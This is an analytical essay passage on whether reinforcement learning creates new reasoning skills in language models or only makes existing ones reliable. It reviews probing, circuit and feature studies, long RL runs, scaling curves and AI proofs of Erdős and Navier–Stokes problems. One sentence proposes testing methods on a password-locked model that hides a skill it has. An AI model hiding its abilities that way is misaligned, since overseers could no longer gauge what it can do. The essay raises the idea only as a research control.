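The number of weights RL changes is little evidence of what it taught. RL changed 31.5% of the weights in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Those more than two billion weights leave ample room for new procedures, but the count doesn't show that RL created any. A small number of changes, as in TinyLoRA, is no more informative because it could either trigger an old skill or make weak steps reliable enough to work together.

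### Which predictions change

A comparison of predictions is closer to behaviour. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B answer AIME problems, then gave the base model the same text and compared the two models' probabilities for each next token. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where p and q are the two models' distributions and m is their average. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 0.69 if they have no token in common. If the base model gives one token 60% and its only rival 40%, and RL shifts these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.06.

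The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the version from SimpleRL-Zoo and at more than 83% for DAPO-32B. SFT changed predictions at far more positions. After RL, the divergence was highest on average at the start of an answer and rose again slightly at the end. Numbers and operators rarely differed, which suggests that RL changed the choice of the next step more than the arithmetic.

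Meng and colleagues tested whether the few large differences matter by having one model write the answer but taking the next token from the other wherever the two diverged by more than a set amount. The table shows the results on AIME 2025. The token counts exclude cases where both models chose the same token.

| Model writing the answer | Tokens swapped in, per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
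|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13 from SimpleRL (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL | 31 from base (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| Base | 230 from DAPO (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| DAPO | 181 from base (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. At the positions with large differences, the RL-trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues conclude that RL mostly reorders tokens that were already likely under the base model, and so leads it to lines of reasoning it could already produce.

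An answer made of plausible tokens can still be very improbable, because the token probabilities multiply, as in the earlier ten-step example. The base model's 5% accuracy shows that it sometimes solves problems without every swapped token, but the multiplication still applies to problems it never solves.

The swaps also give the base model a lot of help, because the RL-trained model chooses them for each problem, as in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments. Each choice among three tokens can convey up to 1.6 bits, so 13 swaps can convey about 21 bits, and specifying an AIME answer takes only 10. The trained model could in principle lead the base model to a solution it would never have found by itself, so the swaps are weaker evidence of latent capability than a fixed opening.

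Accuracy drops when tokens from the base model are inserted into the trained model's answers, but this result is harder to interpret. The trained model gives those tokens low probability, and any improbable token may lead to a wrong answer, whatever its source. Inserting equally improbable tokens sampled from the trained model would show how much of the drop comes from losing what RL taught.

### A signal of arithmetic error

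A model's predictions could stay similar while the computation behind them changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) examines activations instead, using *probes*, which are small classifiers that learn to read one fact from a model's activations. Here, that fact is whether an earlier step contains a mistake.

The researchers took GSM8K problems that OLMo-2-1B-Instruct had solved and planted an arithmetic error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number. They had the model continue from there and applied the probe to its activations at the next step that used the wrong result. They did this for 13 checkpoints from one RL run and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen flawed case above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

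When the mistake was an added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a range no wider than the measurement error. AUROC was also flat for two other kinds of mistake. As a control, Bangera and Gupta trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance on the reasoning steps. The method can therefore detect changes from training, but it found them only where the model states its answer.

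During the same run, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 updates, when much of the effect of RL may already have occurred, as it had in the Olmo-3 experiments with fixed openings.

The signal also had little room to grow. In a larger sample, probes on the sixth of the model's 16 layers detected the planted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.983. Probes show only that the information is present, and the model could still learn to act on it. Noticing a wrong sum is also a different skill from planning a solution. Bangera and Gupta limit their claim to arithmetic errors in one small model, and the evidence supports that claim better than it supports their title.

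### Attention heads that appear after training

Other researchers report new components. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated how much each connection in a network contributes to its output on a problem and kept the 5,000 strongest, which form a *circuit*. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

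SFT on reasoning traces added many attention heads to the circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and most of them stayed. GRPO added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. In a small Llama model, GRPO added many more heads after 500 updates, perhaps because that model started out weaker at mathematics. Park and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as GRPO making better use of existing pathways instead of building new ones.

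The method cannot establish that the heads labeled "emergent" are new. A head gets that label if it ranks just below the 5,000-connection cutoff before training and just above it afterward. The two circuits also come from different text. The base model's prompt ends with an opening such as "To determine", and the trained model's ends with one such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Different openings lead the same network into different styles of answer, so some "emergent" heads might also appear in the base model's circuit if that model were given the trained model's prompt.

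One of the paper's own experiments supports this. Park and colleagues took the heads that had emerged under GRPO and halved their activity in the starting model. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. That is a difference of only three problems, but its scores on MATH and AMC also changed, rising by several points, so the heads evidently had some effect before GRPO.

Switching off emergent heads lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.6% to 16.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1, but raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Both models learned by distillation, so neither result shows what RL adds.

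### Features that gain a role

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the strongest claim that RL creates something new. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activations of one layer as mixtures of 24,576 patterns, or *features*. A feature scored high if it was active mainly on words from a preset list of reasoning words, and on many of the words in that list. The researchers tracked these scores through 29 checkpoints, from the second update to the 58th.

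Thirteen features started with scores near zero and ended with clearly positive ones. One responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, another to headings such as "Identify the condition", and a third to "we can write" before an equation. The researchers conclude that the base model lacked these behaviours and that RL created them.

A score near zero doesn't establish that a feature is absent. The score subtracts a feature's share of activity on other words from its share on reasoning words, so a feature that is equally active on both also scores about zero. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on the final RL model. Its features are fitted to that model and may describe earlier checkpoints badly, even if those checkpoints perform the same computation in a slightly different form. For the same reason, an autoencoder trained on the base model could make old features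 seem to disappear.

Learning the answer format could by itself make a feature for "The final answer is" more prominent, and the experiments with one training problem showed that much of this model's gain from RL comes from learning that format. Park and colleagues also cite a warning by Ma and others that supposed reasoning features often track the wording of a chain of thought rather than the reasoning in it.

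The number of new features doesn't match the improvement in accuracy either. Training only on hard problems produced 35 features that didn't emerge at any other difficulty level, while training only on medium problems produced four. But the model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 30.9% before training to only 31.9% after the hard problems, and to 38.1% after the medium ones.

The researchers also used reasoning features as an additional training signal, which raised the average score from 36.7% to 38.4%. Most of that gain comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024. Even a larger gain would show only that the features are useful and would leave open whether RL created them.

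### What a decisive test would need

A better test would start from a task with strong behavioural evidence of a new skill, such as Qu's digit operations, where the model could do each step but failed every chained problem. Suppose RL taught it to turn 41907 into 19074 and then 49074 without writing down the middle string. Researchers could look for the activations that carry 19074 from one operation to the next, and replace them with those for 52018. If the answer changed to 82018, they would have found the pathway that joins the two steps.

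They would then look for the same pathway in the model before RL, using the same text and a method tuned on neither model. If the pathway already worked there but the model didn't use it, applying the same nudge to every problem should make the old model solve the chains. If no such nudge worked, but copying the pathway's changed weights into the old model did, RL would probably have built the pathway. Yan and colleagues used a similar transplant to trace memorised answers to particular layers.

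Researchers might fail to find a skill in a model before RL only because their method is too weak, so they would have to test the method first on models whose history they know. They could compare a password-locked model, which has the skill but hides it, with an otherwise identical model that never learned it. A method that can't tell those two apart before RL can't show whether RL revealed an ability or created it.

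## Long training runs and frontier systems

Many of the results that favour the surfacing hypothesis come from small models and short training runs. Wang, Dravid and colleagues, for example, stopped after 300 updates, whereas the shortcuts in the symbol-rewriting network took about 12,500 updates to overtake single-rule steps. Commercial developers train for much longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, equivalent to 3.75% of its pretraining computation, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1. If new methods appear only late in training, academic experiments could have ended too early to detect them.

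### ProRL and its starting model

In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA tested longer training with ProRL, short for prolonged RL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates, which took 16,000 GPU-hours, and later released a second version with 3,000 updates. The training tasks covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and ReasoningGym puzzles.

ProRL periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model, so that gains could build on one another. It also skipped questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, and raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

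They reported that on many tasks the starting model never found a correct answer, no matter how many times it tried, while the trained model solved every problem. They concluded that RL had discovered solution methods absent from the base model.

That "base model" was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from R1's solutions to reason at length. If RL gave it a new ability, the original Qwen model very probably lacked that ability too, so the gain would still count against the surfacing hypothesis. But if the model already had the ability before RL, it may have learned it from R1, so its successes are not evidence that pretraining taught the ability.

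Wu and colleagues re-tested the starting model on ReasoningGym, focusing on tasks that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the starting model, then by ProRL.

| Task | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 / 18 | 32 / 100 | 48 / 100 | 100 / 100 (8,192) |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0 / 88 | 25 / 100 | 41 / 100 | 90 / 100 (4,096) |
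| One-dimensional patterns | 1 / 4 | 35 / 56 | 46 / 58 | 57 / 68 (2,048) |
| Family relationships | 14 / 84 | 90 / 86 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 88 (1,024) |

On the first two tasks, the starting model solved no problems in one attempt but almost half of them when given 1,024 attempts. The original claim of total failure therefore doesn't hold for these tasks. Wu and colleagues' more tolerant checking may explain part of the discrepancy.

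The figures for more than 1,024 attempts need some caution, because something in the evaluation may have changed at the largest budgets. On average, each extra attempt should solve fewer new problems than the one before it. The starting model's score on graph colouring rose by 4 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, so the next 1,024 should have added about 8 points at most, apart from chance, but they added 36. On the one-dimensional patterns, both models had almost stopped improving by 1,024 attempts, and then both jumped by 10 or 11 points.

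Training for longer did not widen ProRL's coverage overall. Across all the benchmarks in the main comparison, the starting model solved 2,563 questions at least once. The first and second versions of ProRL each solved 2,436, although the second version's extra training changed which ones. Four of the eight researchers behind this re-analysis also worked on ProRL, so it is only partly independent. But a bias towards their earlier work would have favoured the opposite result.

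ProRL is still good evidence that long training can make rare successes routine. It is much weaker evidence that training can produce solutions the starting model could not reach, because that claim rests mainly on a few puzzles, such as boxnet, where the trained model stayed ahead at every sampling budget.

### More answers to each question

The second version of ProRL had stopped improving by its 3,000th update. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted training from that point but sampled 512 answers to each question instead of 16.

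They argue that when an update strengthens the correct answers in a group, it can take probability away from correct answers outside it, because probabilities must add up to one. A solution that the model writes 1% of the time is absent from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for one update to one choice of token. They split the change in the total probability of correct tokens into two parts. The part from sampled tokens is never negative, while the part from unsampled tokens can be negative but shrinks as the group grows.

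They also simulated 1,000 updates on a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. Some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but none did when groups were very large. A real model's answers are long sequences whose probabilities depend on the same weights, so neither result guarantees that a larger group will preserve every solution.

The next table compares the two ways of continuing the run. The answers are in millions.

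| Answers per question | Further updates | Hours | Answers sampled | Mathematics | Code | ReasoningGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 10.4 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 11.2 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 20.0 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With roughly the same number of answers, larger groups produced better scores in less time. Part of the time saving came from the GPUs, which generated answers almost twice as fast when they worked on many answers to the same question. The improvement was real but small. Across more than 10,000 problems, the new method's average single-attempt accuracy was a third of a percentage point higher.

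Liu and colleagues infer that some apparent limits of RLVR come from sampling too few answers. Their results show that the plateau was not a fixed limit for this model, but the comparison measures only single-attempt accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model solved new kinds of problems. On some of the hardest benchmarks, neither method brought consistent gains.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Each update used 65,536 answers (512 for each of 128 questions), up from 8,192 before. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 while keeping the total fixed, and found almost no effect. The larger total could therefore explain some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues attribute to more answers per question, though Khatri and colleagues tested far fewer than 512.

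### Ceilings and speed

Khatri and colleagues carried out the largest public study of how RL improves with computation, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates. They held back 1,000 problems from the training set, sampled 16 answers to each at regular intervals, and fitted the average success rate to an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

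R is the success rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose a model starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 2,000 hours and a B of 2. It reaches 43% after 2,000 hours, about 54% after 4,000, and almost 61% after 20,000. A more efficient method with a C_mid of 1,000 hours would reach about 54% after 2,000 hours, but both would approach the same ceiling. Someone who compared the two methods at 2,000 hours could easily mistake a difference in speed for a difference in ceiling.

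Several changes raised the fitted ceiling. The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these mismatches distort the updates. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer reduced the mismatches and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's training objective with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling a great deal. Larger batches and a higher limit on answer length slowed early training but led to higher ceilings. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation.

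Other choices mainly affected speed. Generating new answers while the previous update was still running let training reach a similar ceiling much sooner, because fewer GPUs sat idle. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference to the speed or the ceiling.

Whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe, however. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time. Most variants had similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Even the numerical fix, which had added nine points in a simpler recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Three identical runs also showed that an estimated ceiling can vary by about two points by chance.

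A ceiling in this sense depends on the model, data and training method together. If more precise arithmetic in one layer can raise it by nine points, a plateau in an ordinary run is poor evidence that RL has reached the limit of what the base model can do. This weakens one argument for the surfacing hypothesis, but it doesn't establish the alternative, because the curve also measures only single-attempt accuracy.

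The smoothness of the curve is a little more evidence. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. If the model had suddenly discovered how to solve a large class of problems, its score should have risen above the prediction, but it didn't. The average score would not show discoveries that each affected only a few problems.

### The argument from AlphaZero

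DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example of RL producing abilities that did not come from earlier training. In 2017 it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a network with random weights. It beat the strongest existing programs without studying any human games.

AlphaZero also gives a good reason to reject the most permissive test of what a model already knows, which is whether the model gives a correct answer any non-zero probability. AlphaZero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, and therefore every possible game, so this test would count superhuman chess as already present in its random weights.

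The usual reply is that language models face a different problem. A game between two beginners still ends in a result, so AlphaZero could learn from its earliest games. It played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate and the games stayed at a useful level of difficulty. It also searched through possible continuations before each move and trained its network towards the moves the search favoured, so it learned from every position as well as from the final result.

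A language model with random weights would learn almost nothing from reinforcement learning, since it would practically never write a correct solution by chance, even in millions of attempts. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough for the model to start receiving rewards.

This explains why RL on language models needs a pretrained start, but pretraining doesn't necessarily limit what RL can achieve. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play until it could beat the best of them. For language models, the practical question is whether training supplies a path of problems that are each just within reach. When their model failed every attempt at a family of Manufactoria puzzles, Sun and colleagues created such a path by giving partial credit. Mathematics has no opponent that automatically adjusts the difficulty, so developers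 have to find or generate suitable problems.

### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026, commercial systems were proving results that no one had published. Such problems avoid the main weakness of tests like MATH-500, which is that a model may recall the answer.

The most transparent test uses problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

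Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while the other four models tested solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. These scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

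By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The latest published training cutoff of any model that Epoch had tested was June 2026, before the first of these solutions appeared, so the models could not have memorised published proofs of these problems. But they could have learned the techniques that the proofs use, and the test setup gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

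OpenAI's own announcements need more caution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems from an unreleased model. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a Lean check removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at that time. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had actually found solutions already in the literature.

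eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model failed on, how much human guidance it received, or what the failed attempts cost. Without those figures, the ten successes don't show how often the model can solve an open problem. Epoch's test is more informative on this point because it counts every failure.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (International Business Times, *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct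 but have so far learned little from it. They had been close to a solution themselves.

A model could have had outside help even on an open problem with no published solution. Mathematicians working on closely related problems had used OpenAI's products with unpublished drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had accessed those mathematicians' private data, but could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that the drafts contributed to the proof, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published the training data.

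### Why new proofs don't settle the question

A correct proof of an open problem shows that the complete system can produce new mathematics, but not which part of the system was responsible. Pretraining could have supplied the techniques and a tendency to combine them, RL could have taught the model to plan and persist, and an enormous search could have turned a rare success into a likely one. For example, if a model had a one-in-5,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 10,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, so their attempts were not independent, and the calculation only illustrates how much a large search could help.

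The content of a proof also doesn't show whether the reasoning came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to that problem before. The pretraining text may well have covered both that branch and the problem's own field, but the connection between them was new, so the two sides could disagree about this solution as they do about the nested string functions.

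The two problems that Astra solved in every attempt would be a good test of this. OpenAI could run the same agent setup on versions of the model saved before and during RL and report how often each one found a proof. If the version from before RL succeeded in one attempt out of fifty, RL would mainly have made an existing ability reliable. If it failed in thousands of attempts and success appeared only late in training, the case for a new ability would be much stronger. The earliest version might need fine-tuning to use the tools, and the researchers would have to make sure this did not teach it new mathematics. OpenAI has published neither the base model nor enough detail about the training for anyone else to run the comparison.
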